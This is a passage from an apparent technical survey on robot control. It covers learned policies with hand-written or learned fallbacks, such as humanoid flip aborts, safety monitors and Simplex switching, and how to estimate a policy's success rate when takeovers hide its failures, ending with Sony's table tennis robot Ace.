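At every control step, 50 times a second, one predictor estimates the probability that the nominal policy could run for another second without anything but the feet touching the ground, and a second predictor does the same for the abort policy. The robot continues the flip while the first estimate is above 0.2. Otherwise, it aborts if the second estimate is above 0.87 and switches to the protective fall if it isn't. The robot can still switch from the abort to the protective fall if the abort starts to go wrong, but it never returns to an earlier policy during the same flip.

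The table shows the results for simulated front flips on a G1 with random disturbances. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Policies available | Flip completed | Robot fell | Head hit the ground | Hand hit the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal only | 62.1 | 37.9 | 27.7 | 36.6 |
| Nominal and abort | 59.6 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Nominal and protective fall | 59.6 | 40.4 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| All three | 59.6 | 26.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |

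The fallbacks lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Neither of them can complete a flip, so a needless alarm turns a would-be success into a failure. This happened to about 4% of the flips that would have succeeded. But the fallbacks also reduced head impacts from 27.7% of runs to 1.6%, so someone who had to pay for broken cameras would keep them despite the lower success rate. Most of this protection remained when the first threshold was 0.01 instead of 0.2. The success rate then matched the nominal policy's, and the head hit the ground in about 4.6% of runs.

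The choice between the two lower-risk versions is less obvious. Adding the protective fall to the abort policy reduced head impacts from 5.0% to 1.6% but raised the share of falls from 7.4% to 26.1%. In about 19 of every 100 runs, the robot fell when the abort policy alone would have kept it standing. The demanding threshold of 0.87 probably explains these extra falls. Adding the protective fall is worthwhile only if a blow to the head is several times as bad as an ordinary fall.

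Ju and colleagues also tested each policy separately at three levels of disturbance. At the mildest level, all three policies succeeded every time. At the strongest, the nominal policy completed 15% of its flips, the abort policy reached a stable stance in 62% of handovers, and the protective fall kept the head clear in 96%.

Experimenters triggered the fallbacks by hand while a real humanoid, the LimX Oli, performed side flips. The abort policy returned the robot to its feet in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective fall spared the head and hands in 12 of 16. With so few trials, the true success rate of the protective fall could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Because the triggers were manual, the trials didn't test the timing of the alarm, and some of the interrupted flips may have been going well.

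They then ran the whole system 18 times, with the first threshold raised to 0.3 to provoke more takeovers. They report 15 successes, but they count a run as a success if the last policy in control achieved its own aim. Only two runs completed the flip. The abort policy took over in 14 runs and landed the robot on its feet in nine, a lower share than the 17 of 19 with a manual trigger. Automatic takeovers may begin in worse positions, but with so few runs, the difference could also be due to chance. Another possible reason is that the system switched to a protective fall in four of the 14 runs, perhaps sooner than it needed to.

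A single network would avoid handovers, so the researchers trained several to see whether one could replace the whole system. One learned by trial and error to do the flip and limit the damage from a fall. Its reward left out the abort policy's aim of landing on both feet, which conflicts with falling protectively. With this network, the robot completed 61.9% of simulated flips but hit its head in 24.0% of runs. Other networks were trained to imitate ideal switching among the three policies, and with the best of these the robot hit its head in 10.1% of runs. The networks learned ways of falling safely but were poor at choosing when to give up the flip, which supports keeping the trigger separate.

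### Standing up by script or by learning

VAPS uses learned fallbacks, whereas the G1's manufacturer supplies a hand-written routine that moves the joints through a fixed sequence to stand the robot up after a fall. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this routine on a real G1 with two learned policies, their own FIRM and the earlier HoST.

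| Surface | Built-in routine | HoST (learned) | FIRM (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat mat | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mat covered with plastic sheets | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The built-in script was far better than one learned policy and about as good as the other. HoST had succeeded in 99.4% of attempts on flat ground in simulation, so a fallback can look excellent in simulation and be almost useless on the robot. The test surface also matters. If nine out of ten falls happen on slippery floors, the script would succeed after about 73% of all falls, even though a test on the dry mat would have suggested 100%.

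*Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) compared a hand-written getting-up script with a learned policy outdoors, on concrete, brick, stone tiles, muddy grass, a grassy slope and snow. The script succeeded in 41.7% of attempts and the learned policy in 78.3%. The script worked on firm, flat concrete, but on brick and tiles the robot's arms got stuck between bumps. On the slope the robot couldn't get into a squat, and on snow it slipped. The script also works only if the robot is lying on its back. For robots lying on their front, the researchers trained a second policy, which rolled the robot over in 98.3% of attempts. Both learned policies were trained on varied ground and from many starting positions, but the one for getting up still sometimes failed on the slope and in the snow.

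Scripts for falling have similar limits. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, Meng and colleagues compared their learned protective policy with a standard "damping mode", in which the joints resist movement but don't aim for any particular pose. The head, hands or other protected parts hit something in 56% of falls with damping and 0.7% with the learned policy. But the learned policy is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground. The researchers say that falls on stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage, so this fallback doesn't yet cover many of the most damaging falls.

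These results don't show that either scripts or learning is better in general. A script is easier to inspect and can be very dependable in the conditions its designers had in mind. Learning can cover many more conditions, but only if they occur in training and the skill transfers to a real robot.

### Switching back and forth

Even a good policy and a good fallback can work badly together if control passes between them too often, a problem called *chattering*. The policy moves the robot towards a safety boundary, the fallback moves it away, the policy regains control, and the cycle repeats. The robot makes little progress, and the switching can make it unstable.

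The reason is that a controller may make an error larger before making it smaller. Suppose that t steps after a takeover, the error is at most κρᵗ times its starting size, where κ is above one and ρ is below one. With κ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the error could grow by a factor of 1.8 in the first step. If the robot switched controllers at every step, ten switches could multiply the error by more than 350, although either controller would have removed it if left alone. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) prevents this with a minimum *dwell time* τ, the number of steps a controller must stay in charge after a switch:

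$$\tau > \frac{\log \kappa}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

In the example, τ has to be at least seven steps. After seven steps, the error is at most 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, times its size at the last switch, so it shrinks from one switch to the next.

A long dwell time can make the learned policy nearly pointless. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) simulated a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. Their fallback, a standard steering rule limited to 0.5 m/s, needed up to 12.45 seconds to settle back onto the path, so they made that the dwell time. The robot could travel about 6 m in that time, which is more than half the length of any straight section on their square-cornered course, where the sections were 7.5 or 10 m long.

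On this course, the learned policy alone averaged 0.730 m/s but strayed up to 1.375 m from the path. The combined system stayed within 0.708 m but averaged only 0.492 m/s. The fallback alone was almost as fast, at 0.490 m/s, and stayed within 0.539 m of the path, so the robot would have done at least as well there with the policy switched off. On a gently curving course, the trigger hardly ever fired and the combined system was faster than the fallback alone.

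Designers can also set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away, as in the rover that waited until it was well clear of obstacles. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) does this for a learned controller that regulates the voltage of a small power network. The fallback takes over if the next step might be unsafe. The learned controller gets control back only if the safety margin would last for several more steps while shrinking at its present rate. VAPS avoids chattering by never switching back, which is practical for a flip but would leave a delivery robot under its fallback's control for the rest of the route.

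### Preparing for real handovers

Wider safety margins give a fallback more time, but they can also reduce how often the policy is in control. Musau and colleagues measured how often their car's main controller stayed in charge as they allowed for larger errors in the model of the car. With exact position data, its share of the driving fell from 80% with no allowance to 38% with an allowance of 45%. When the car estimated its position from its own sensors, the share fell from 77% to less than 2%. A margin that seems acceptable in an ideal simulation may leave a real robot running on its fallback almost all the time.

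In the earlier example, giving the fallback its own sensor would remove the shared cause of failure and could bring joint failures back towards one in 10,000. VAPS doesn't have this protection, because its predictors use the same observations as the policies they monitor. But a separate sensor doesn't help with a wet floor, which affects both controllers however well they measure it.

The most direct remedy is to train and test the fallback in the states where the policy hands over. Ju and colleagues ran their nominal policy under disturbances, saved the simulator's state at many points and started training the abort policy from those states. Starting from realistic handovers affected the predictors' switching decisions more than network design, observation history length and sensor choice combined. Meng and colleagues first trained their protective policy from random poses just above the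 ground, and protected parts still hit something in 43% of falls. Further training from the states in which their predictor had detected falls reduced this to 0.7%, although they also introduced a more detailed model of the robot's body at that stage.

Even a large number of tests can't make up for the situations they leave out. Jäger and colleagues ran nearly 1.2 million simulations of their fallback and concluded that the robot would stray at most 0.681 m after the fallback took over. With a deliberately undertrained policy on the square course, the robot strayed 0.936 m because the simulated paths hadn't included such sharp corners.

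Engineers also have to repeat some of this work when they change the policy, since a new policy may fail in new ways. When Meng and colleagues switched to a walking controller with a different gait, the protective policy still halved the peak contact force compared with damping, but they had to retrain the fall predictor. VAPS likewise needs a new predictor for each new nominal policy. Engineers who use a learned trigger therefore lose one advantage of runtime assurance, which is that the safety check stays valid when the policy changes.

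## How to measure what the policy can do alone

A policy's success rate without help depends on q, the chance that it would have completed a run if nothing had taken over. Testers can observe q directly, bound it or predict it. The methods below are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, starting with those that let the policy act unaided and ending with those that depend on assumptions about what it would have done.

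### Switching the fallback off

The most direct test is to run the robot with every takeover disabled, under the conditions expected in use, and record how often it completes the task. This is practical where failure has minor consequences, such as in a simulator or with a small arm handling soft objects.

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) tested a simulated drone that had to visit three to six waypoints in a forest. A learned policy set the drone's velocity from camera images. A hand-written shield stored obstacles the camera had detected in the last 15 seconds and changed commands that would have brought the drone too close to them. The drone flew the same 180 missions with and without the shield.

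| Outcome | Policy alone | Policy with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the last waypoint | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crashed | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Ran out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

In the densest forests, the policy succeeded in 6.7% of missions alone and 46.7% with the shield. Lee had used some of the missions to tune the shield, which could have inflated its results. The shielded drone succeeded in 52.1% of the 144 missions not used for tuning, so the gain was not specific to the missions that were.

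The main assumption is that the test conditions resemble those in use, which may not be true of a simulator. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya et al., 2025) compared simulated and real tests of the same robot-arm policies. One policy usually succeeded at putting a toy eggplant in a sink with the real robot but did very badly at the same task in simulation.

A tester can also switch the fallback off only when it would take over. In the earlier example, the robot had 100 takeovers in 1,000 runs, and its policy-alone rate could be anywhere from 89.1% to 99.1%. If the tester ignores 50 of the 100 alarms, chosen at random, and the policy completes 20 of those runs, q is about 40%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 54%. The policy-alone rate is then about 93%, and its range shrinks from ten points to less than three, leaving aside chance variation in the other 900 runs. The alarms must be chosen at random because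 q will come out too high if an operator ignores only those that look harmless.

### Testing the policy, the fallback and both

A full ablation also tests the fallback alone. In Rana and colleagues' reaching test, the hand-written controller succeeded exactly as often alone as with the policy. Testing only the policy alone and the two together would have made the policy look much more important to the success rate than it was.

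Each version should face the same starting positions, random disturbances and time limit. Testers should also decide in advance which runs to include and count them all, because each version may fail to finish different kinds of runs. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did both in *LIBERO-MAX*, a study of how policies cope with sudden changes, such as a target that moves. They ran 8,000 pairs of simulated tasks. In each pair, the robot took exactly the same actions in both runs until the change happened in one of them. They also kept the pairs in which the robot never got far enough for the change to happen.

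*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned policy called Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on simulated household tasks, in paired runs with and without a supervisor. The supervisor was a large AI model that monitored the robot's cameras and could reword the policy's instructions or briefly take over the robot with code it wrote on the spot. The policy completed 115 of 200 scenes alone (57.5%) and 141 with the supervisor (70.5%).

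| | Succeeded with supervisor | Failed with supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded alone | 104 | 11 |
| Failed alone | 37 | 48 |

The outcome changed in 48 scenes. If the supervisor made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 37 to 11 would occur only about twice in 10,000 experiments.

The supervisor may not have rescued all 37. Shen and colleagues also ran the policy with software that only repeated the original instruction at regular intervals. With this software, the policy completed 113 scenes, almost as many as it had alone, but it solved 17 that it had previously failed and failed 19 that it had previously solved. Outcomes can evidently change from one run to the next without any real help, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence that a takeover rescued the robot.

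The published counts also give an estimate of q. The supervisor took over in 65 scenes, and 20 of those runs succeeded. The policy alone succeeded in 14 of the same scenes, so q is about 22%. The takeovers therefore added a net six successes. The other 20 extra successes were split evenly between runs with reworded instructions and runs in which the supervisor only watched. The ten in which it only watched were probably luck, since repeating the original instruction also solved nine of those scenes.

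Shen and colleagues did not test the supervisor without the policy. They mention another system, HexaShell, in which an AI model controls the robot through code, with no learned motion policy. HexaShell scored 59.3% on the same benchmark without task-specific preparation, while the policy scored 57.5%. The scenes differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they are close enough to make testing the fallback alone worthwhile.

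Other recent studies report assisted and unassisted results side by side. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested real robot arms on four tasks. The task policy alone succeeded in 77.5% of attempts on average, and in 87.5% when the robot could also use separate recovery skills. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) found that a simple script, which moves the arm back and lets the same policy try again, reduced failures by 19% to 48% on long simulated tasks.

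*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes an assembly test with 100 trials per task and version. Adding an AI agent that could recover dropped parts raised the number of completed toy tractors from 71 to 97. As the survey points out, this doesn't show how often the runs in which the agent stepped in would have succeeded anyway. A reader could calculate that from the takeover rate p and the success rate after a takeover s₁, because the earlier formula for the gain can be rearranged as

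$$q = s_1 - \frac{C - A}{p}$$

where C is the combined success rate and A the policy-alone rate. For example, if the agent had intervened in 40 of the 100 tractor trials and 38 of those had succeeded, q would be 0.95 − 0.26/0.40, or 30%.

### Counting every takeover as a failure

If nobody can run the policy alone, a tester can still record ordinary assisted runs and count only those completed without a takeover as successes. This gives the lower bound derived earlier on the policy's success rate when it runs alone. The tester doesn't have to guess what the policy would have done without a takeover, but the records must include every kind of help.

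Shen and colleagues' results show how easy it is to overlook some of the supervisor's help. If only taking control of the robot counts as help, the policy completed 121 of 200 scenes unaided, or 60.5%. This should be a lower bound on the policy's success rate alone, but it is higher than the 57.5% the policy achieved when run alone. The supervisor had also reworded the instructions in another 31 runs, 19 of which succeeded. Counting those 19 as failures lowers the bound to 51%. The supervisor intervened in some way in 48% of the runs, so the upper bound, which counts all of those runs as successes, is 99%.

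The bound also depends on the trigger, because an overly sensitive one produces many takeovers and makes a good policy look bad. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends publishing the intervention rate with a description of the detector and the data used to set its threshold.

### Why ordinary survival analysis fails

Medical researchers have a standard way of handling patients who leave a study before its end. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the proportion who would survive to the end as

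$$\hat{S} = \prod_i \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where nᵢ is the number still under observation just before the i-th time at which anyone dies, and dᵢ is the number who die then. A patient who leaves early counts in nᵢ until leaving and not afterwards. Statisticians call this *censoring*. The method assumes that patients who leave have the same future risk as those who stay.

A takeover censors a robot's run, because it hides whether the policy would have failed on its own. Standard survival estimates assume that censoring is unrelated to the risk of failure. That might be true if runs ended early because the laboratory closed for the night, but it isn't true when someone takes over because the robot is in trouble.

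In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to take over when its progress stalled. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) found a similar pattern among drivers, whose assistance systems were more likely to disengage when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead more sharply than a model of human driving predicted.

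The resulting bias can be very large. Suppose a robot does 100 ten-minute runs with an operator standing by. Two runs fail after three minutes, and the operator takes over in 18 others after five minutes. Of the remaining 80, two fail after eight minutes, the operator takes over in 18 after nine minutes, and 60 finish unaided. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the policy's success rate is

$$\frac{98}{100} \times \frac{78}{80} = 95.6\%$$

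If the policy would have failed in all 36 runs in which the operator took over, its true success rate is 60%. The method goes wrong because it assumes that the 18 runs interrupted after five minutes would have succeeded as often as the runs that continued, and that the 18 interrupted after nine minutes would all have succeeded. Dropping the 36 runs is hardly better, because it gives 60 successes in 64 runs, or 94%.

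The error could also go the other way if operators mostly took over when the robot was doing well, for example to finish an easy task sooner.

### Simulating what would have happened

A simulation can continue a run from the moment of takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) used this method for self-driving cars in the Phoenix area. Its data cover 6.1 million miles driven in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and 65,000 miles driven between January 2019 and September 2020 with nobody at the wheel.

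For each operator takeover, Schwall and colleagues followed these steps:

1. They gave a simulator the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with its recorded sensor data. The car's own software then drove the simulated car for the next few seconds.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve.
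4. If the two still touched, they counted a contact and estimated its severity.

The third step is necessary because people would have reacted to what the car did without the operator. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulated Waymo slows while the car behind follows its recorded path, the simulation shows a rear-end collision that the driver would probably have avoided by braking.

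Fewer than 0.1% of the takeovers, 27 in all, led to contact in simulation. The cars also had 20 real contacts, for a total of 47. In two of the real cases, the simulation predicted a worse result than what happened, so the paper counts them as simulated and lists 18 actual and 29 simulated events. Eight of the 47 were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. Five of those were simulated, so counting only actual events would have left three.

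The simulations also show how loose the previous method's bound can be. If 27 contacts came from less than 0.1% of the takeovers, there were more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 230 miles. Most had nothing to do with safety, so counting each as a failure would make the software look far worse than it does from Schwall and colleagues' total of 47 contacts, or about one every 130,000 miles.

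That figure depends on assumptions about how other people would react. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane at night. Schwall and colleagues assumed the car's driver was too impaired or tired to react, so in the simulation the car hit the stopped Waymo at 29 mph. An alert driver might have swerved. The study's models give a single response to each situation, although real people's reaction times vary. The models are also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check them.

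The simulations used the software version each car was running when the operator took over. Waymo had since used lessons from these takeovers to improve its software, so testing the newer version on them could have been misleading. The results therefore mainly describe how the cars drove in 2019.

Later studies have measured errors caused by modelling other traffic badly. *AETHER* (2026) ran four driving systems through the same reconstructed scenes twice, once with other vehicles following their recorded paths and once with vehicles that reacted. Reactive traffic reduced collisions that weren't the tested car's fault by 0.28 per run. In the runs with recorded traffic, nearly all of these collisions were rear-end collisions, which Waymo's third step is meant to correct. The rate of collisions that were the tested car's fault hardly changed.

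A driver model can also be too cautious. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) reports a pilot simulation in which one car followed another that braked sharply. The following car used a common driver model with default settings and kept such a large gap that it never hit the car ahead. A tester who used those settings after takeovers would miss collisions that real drivers might have.

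On a real road, nobody can check a prediction about what would have happened under a different action, because each event happens only once. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) therefore tests prediction methods in a simulator, which can rerun the same situation with a different action to get the correct answer for comparison.

Testers can apply this idea directly to robots that already work in a simulator. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps. From these saved states, they either let the policy continue or ran a script that paused the arm, sometimes released the object, and drew the arm back before the policy resumed. They ran 128,340 continuations in total.

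They first checked that restored runs repeated the original movements exactly, and in all 3,000 tests they did. A stricter check then found a mismatch in the policy's observations in one group of tasks, so they reran the affected cases. Without that check, some continuations would have measured how the policy behaved with the wrong inputs.

Of one policy's 66 failed runs, 14 had at least one saved state from which the policy would probably have succeeded if it had tried again. Adding the script as an option raised this number to 34. But in tests with two deliberately weakened policies, the script lowered the number, in one case from 50 to 43 of 51 failures. A tester can estimate q for the simulated robot by restoring the state at each takeover, letting the policy continue several times, and averaging the share of successes.

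If a tester can't restore the exact situation, they can compare similar ones. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) found that a simulated robot explored 7.7 square metres more after an intervention than when it carried on alone in closely matched conditions. This comparison works only if the situations are matched on whatever made help necessary. If they aren't matched on wheel damage, for instance, the runs without help may be the easier ones.

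### Logging what the policy would have done

When a person or another controller has to drive throughout, the policy can still receive the sensor readings and propose an action at every step, while a computer records each proposal next to the action the robot executed. This is safe and produces a lot of data. It can also reveal dangerous proposals, as it did for Phan and colleagues' rover.

Scoring a policy's proposals without executing them is a poor way to estimate its success rate, because the proposals never affect the situations the policy faces next. If a policy makes a fatal mistake once in 1,000 steps on average, 99.9% of its proposals look fine. At 50 steps a second, it would still complete a one-minute run only about 5% of the time. Even that figure assumes that the policy makes mistakes no more often in situations created by its own actions than in those where it was scored.

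A policy can closely match an expert on recorded flights and still fail when it flies alone. An early version of the policy for Lee's drone learned by imitating an expert program that had a complete map of the forest. On 5,000 moments from new expert flights, the policy's proposed velocity differed from the expert's by a median of 0.02 m/s, but it completed none of 60 missions when flying on its own.

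The policy had learned to repeat the last command, which was one of its inputs. During the expert's flights, the last command came from the expert and was almost always close to the next one, so copying it gave nearly perfect answers. When the policy flew alone, it copied its own commands and nothing corrected its drift. Lee confirmed this by swapping inputs between different moments. Swapping the last command changed the policy's proposed command by a median of 0.85 m/s, while swapping the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01 m/s, which showed that the policy barely used the image or the goal.

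Zhou and colleagues compared the actions proposed by several published robot-arm policies with recorded demonstrations. The policies that matched the demonstrations more closely tended to do worse on the real robot.

### How many runs a claim needs

The 3/n rule used earlier for flight hours also tells a tester how many runs a reliability claim needs. If a policy fails with probability f in each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on f is the value that makes this chance 5%:

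$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred runs without a failure therefore support a claim of only about 97% reliability. Claiming 99.9% requires about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. The wall-climbing robot described earlier succeeded in all 128 of its final simulated tests, which supports a success rate of at least 97.7% in that simulation.

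These limits apply only to the policy and conditions tested. For example, three thousand runs on a dry floor provide very little evidence of how the policy would perform on a wet one.

Comparing two versions also takes many runs. According to a standard formula that Lee sets out, each version needs about 356 runs to give an 80% chance that a rise in success rate from 60% to 70% will be statistically significant. Pairing the runs can reduce that number.

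### Help for the policy and help for the test station

Zhou and colleagues built AutoEval to make large numbers of real tests practical. A robot arm tries a task such as opening a drawer, and a neural network classifies the attempt as a success or failure from a camera image. A second learned policy then puts everything back for the next attempt. If the reset fails, the system messages a person on call.

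In one 24-hour period, the station ran about 850 attempts and needed human help three times. Each time, a person checked the objects and put them back in place, and sometimes moved the arm after a motor failed. This kept the station running but didn't help the tested policy complete a task, so it shouldn't count as a takeover. Freeing a stuck gripper during an attempt, however, would help the policy.

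Reports should therefore give the two kinds of help separately. *LEAF* (2026) makes this easier by sorting runs into four groups: those completed without an error, those in which the robot corrected its own error, those that succeeded only after someone or something reset the scene for another attempt, and failures. Only the first two count towards its main success rate.

AutoEval's scores still reflect a policy with some protection. Software keeps the arm inside a safe area, and if a motor fails during an attempt, the system discards that attempt from the score and repeats it. Many of these motor failures happened because the arm had hit something hard, which may have been the policy's fault. If a policy succeeded in 30 of 50 scored attempts and another 15 ended in motor failure, its published success rate would be 60%, but counting those 15 as failures would lower it to 46%.

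At this pace, 3,000 attempts would take about three and a half days, so a claimed success rate of 99.9% could be tested on simple tasks if the automatic judge were much more accurate. When Zhou and colleagues examined 50 attempts at one task, the system had wrongly recorded three as successes. A judge with a 6% error rate is still useful for comparing policies with very different abilities, but its errors would hide a failure rate of one in 1,000.

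### If testing alone is unsafe or seems irrelevant

Running a heavy robot without its fallback may be reckless, particularly near people. Lee's unshielded drone crashed in 130 of 180 missions, which was acceptable only because the crashes were simulated. Testers can reduce the danger with padding, a safety harness or lower speeds, but the results then apply to those conditions. If the risk is still too high, they should leave the fallback on and publish bounds on the policy-alone rate, with a simulated estimate if they have a good simulator. They should also state that this makes the rate less certain.

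A different objection is that the test is irrelevant because the robot will always have its fallback. This is a good argument when the question is whether the robot is safe enough to use. Engineers still need the policy-alone rate to decide whether the fallback is doing more good than harm. Let b be the policy's success rate alone, r the share of its successes that survive when the fallback is on, and s the share of its failures that the fallback turns into successes. As Shen and colleagues show, the fallback avoids lowering the overall success rate only if

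$$r \ge 1 - \frac{1-b}{b}\,s$$

With a rescue rate of 43.5%, as in their main test, a policy that succeeds 50% of the time alone can lose up to 43.5% of its successes to the fallback before its overall success rate falls. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time alone, the limit is only 2.3% of its successes. A fallback that was very useful for a weaker policy may therefore lower the success rate of a stronger one.

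Shen and colleagues tested another team's supervisor, Harness VLA, in this way. Its developers had reported a gain of about 29 percentage points with the policy they had prepared it for. With the stronger Xiaomi policy and no new preparation, it rescued three of the policy's 20 failures but turned four of the 30 successes into failures. The robot completed 29 of 50 scenes with the supervisor and 30 without it.

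## Which part of a hybrid robot earned its results

Testers in a laboratory can run a policy with and without its fallback and compare the results, but a public contest usually gives only one result for the whole machine. Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, is a useful case because its engineers have published a lot about its parts. Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues describe it in *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (Nature, April 2026).

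Ace holds its racket on an arm with eight joints, tracks the ball with nine cameras and measures its spin with three more. In April 2025 it played five elite players, who trained for about 20 hours a week, and two professionals. It won three of the five matches against elite players and lost both against professionals, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that Ace won seven of 13 games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals. With so few games, the 95% interval for Ace's game win rate against elite players is 29% to 77%.

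### One control cycle

During a rally, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation chooses an action every 32 milliseconds. It receives the last 15 estimates of the ball's position and spin, the state the arm will be in when its current movement ends, and a description of the desired shot, such as where the ball should land and how much spin it should have.

The action doesn't go straight to the motors. A hand-written optimiser converts it into a target for each joint and computes the smoothest movement that ends at or near that target 32 milliseconds later. It divides the movement into four pieces of 8 milliseconds and solves

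$$\min \sum_{l=0}^{3} \tfrac{1}{2}\, j_l^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x_4 - x_{\text{target}}| \le \Delta x, \qquad x_4 \in X_\infty$$

along with limits on the joint's motion during each piece. Here j_l is the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in piece l, x₄ is the joint's position, speed and acceleration at the end, and Δx is the permitted deviation from the target. X_∞ is the set of states from which the joint can keep within its limits indefinitely. It resembles the recoverable region in Simplex, but it covers joint limits instead of obstacles.

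Next, a planner computes a reset, a nearly time-optimal movement from the end of that motion to a resting pose. If both the motion and the reset pass a collision check, the robot executes the motion. Otherwise, it executes the reset from the previous cycle. As with the plan checking that Mehmood and colleagues studied, the robot always has a checked fallback.

In a normal shot, the learned policy chooses the approach and swing. After every hit, the planner takes over and runs a scripted reset that brings the arm back to rest. The fastest racket movement that Dürr and colleagues recorded, 19.8 metres per second, happened during a reset, so the planner produced it. The fastest racket speed at the moment of hitting the ball was 11.5 metres per second.

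The network chooses an action about 31 times a second. The motors receive a thousand commands a second because the software samples the optimiser's smooth movement at that rate. Sony AI's project web page, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, makes this division harder to see by describing the learned control policy as operating at 1 kHz, which is the rate of the motor commands.

### Choosing the shot and the resting pose

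The network plays the shot, but in April 2025 other software chose which shot to play. In some games Ace used one network throughout and drew the target and spin at random, with a bias towards extreme shots. In others, a hand-written rule picked one of several networks based on the incoming ball's spin, and used a special smashing network for high balls with strong topspin. Against the professionals, Ace sometimes used a statistical model, trained on data from elite players, to predict which shot was most likely to win the point.

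The engineers could also change how Ace chose its shots during a match. In one game, the opponent called a time-out at 6-5, and Ace played the rest of the game with a different method. Dürr and colleagues say that mixing methods within a game hurt Ace's performance. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, explains in the company's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) that most of the reinforcement learning went into the skill of hitting the ball, and that tactics and strategy still had room to improve.

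The resting pose may also matter. In seven games against elite players, a routine chose poses from which the arm could move quickly in many directions. Dürr and colleagues call this routine the "prepare policy", but it works from the arm's geometry and isn't a trained network. Ace won five of those seven games and two of the other six. If the routine made no difference, a split at least this favourable would happen about one time in five. The routine also may not be the reason for the difference, because Ace used the same network in all seven games and mostly used the spin-based rule in the others.

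### Serves without the learned policy

The rally network takes no part in the serves. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team made them. The researchers recorded people tossing a ball with one arm and adapted the movement to the robot, which tosses the ball from a small cup on the racket's handle. An optimiser then computed a swing that met the ball at a chosen time, speed and racket angle. A search program tried many combinations of these settings in a simulator and kept those that produced legal serves with the desired spin, speed or placement.

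This search is a kind of trial-and-error learning, so "hand-written" doesn't quite describe the result. But the result is a fixed movement, which the robot doesn't adjust to the ball even if the toss drifts. In a later test of 100 serves designed in simulation, 54 worked on the real robot without further tuning.

People then selected the serves. For the matches against professionals in April 2025, experts practised against each serve and rated its difficulty from 1 to 100. The 13 serves rated above 50 went into a library. The library for the matches against elite players had 15 serves, and in those matches a simple rule chose one that Ace hadn't used recently and that had a different kind of spin from the last. Against the professionals, the software favoured serves with high ratings and adjusted the ratings after every point.

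According to Sony AI (2026), Ace scored 16 direct points from serves against the elite players, who scored eight between them. A direct point means the opponent failed to return the serve, so the learned policy contributed nothing to those 16. A game takes 11 points to win, so Ace scored at least 77 points in its seven wins. Direct points could decide a close game, but they made up at most about a fifth of Ace's total against the elite players.

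### Points won when the opponent served

A serve can also help win a point indirectly, for example by forcing a weak return. One way to separate the serve's effect from the rest of Ace's play is to look at the points in which the opponent served, because Ace didn't use its serve library in them.

Torrente and colleagues report confidence intervals for Ace's win rate on points it served and on points its opponent served, adding each new session to the earlier totals. In April 2025, the intervals were 40.8% to 55.3% when Ace served and 44.7% to 59.2% when its opponent served. By April 2026, the cumulative intervals were 51.5% to 58.7% and 49.9% to 57.1%, respectively. These intervals are enough to estimate the win rates for the first session and for all later sessions combined.

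| | April 2025 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serves by Ace | 177 | 547 |
| Direct points | 20 (11%) | 56 (10%) |
| Points won when Ace served | about 48% | about 57% |
| Points won when the opponent served | about 52% | about 54% |

In April 2025, Ace won no more points on its own serve than on its opponents' serve, even though 20 of its serves won the point directly. It won only about 41% of the other points it served, and it may have lost some of those by serving badly. There is no sign that its serves gave it an overall advantage in that session.

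In the later sessions, Ace won more than half of the points either way, although many of its opponents were professionals. The gap between 57% and 54% is small enough to be chance. For comparison, professional players win about 53% of the points they serve.

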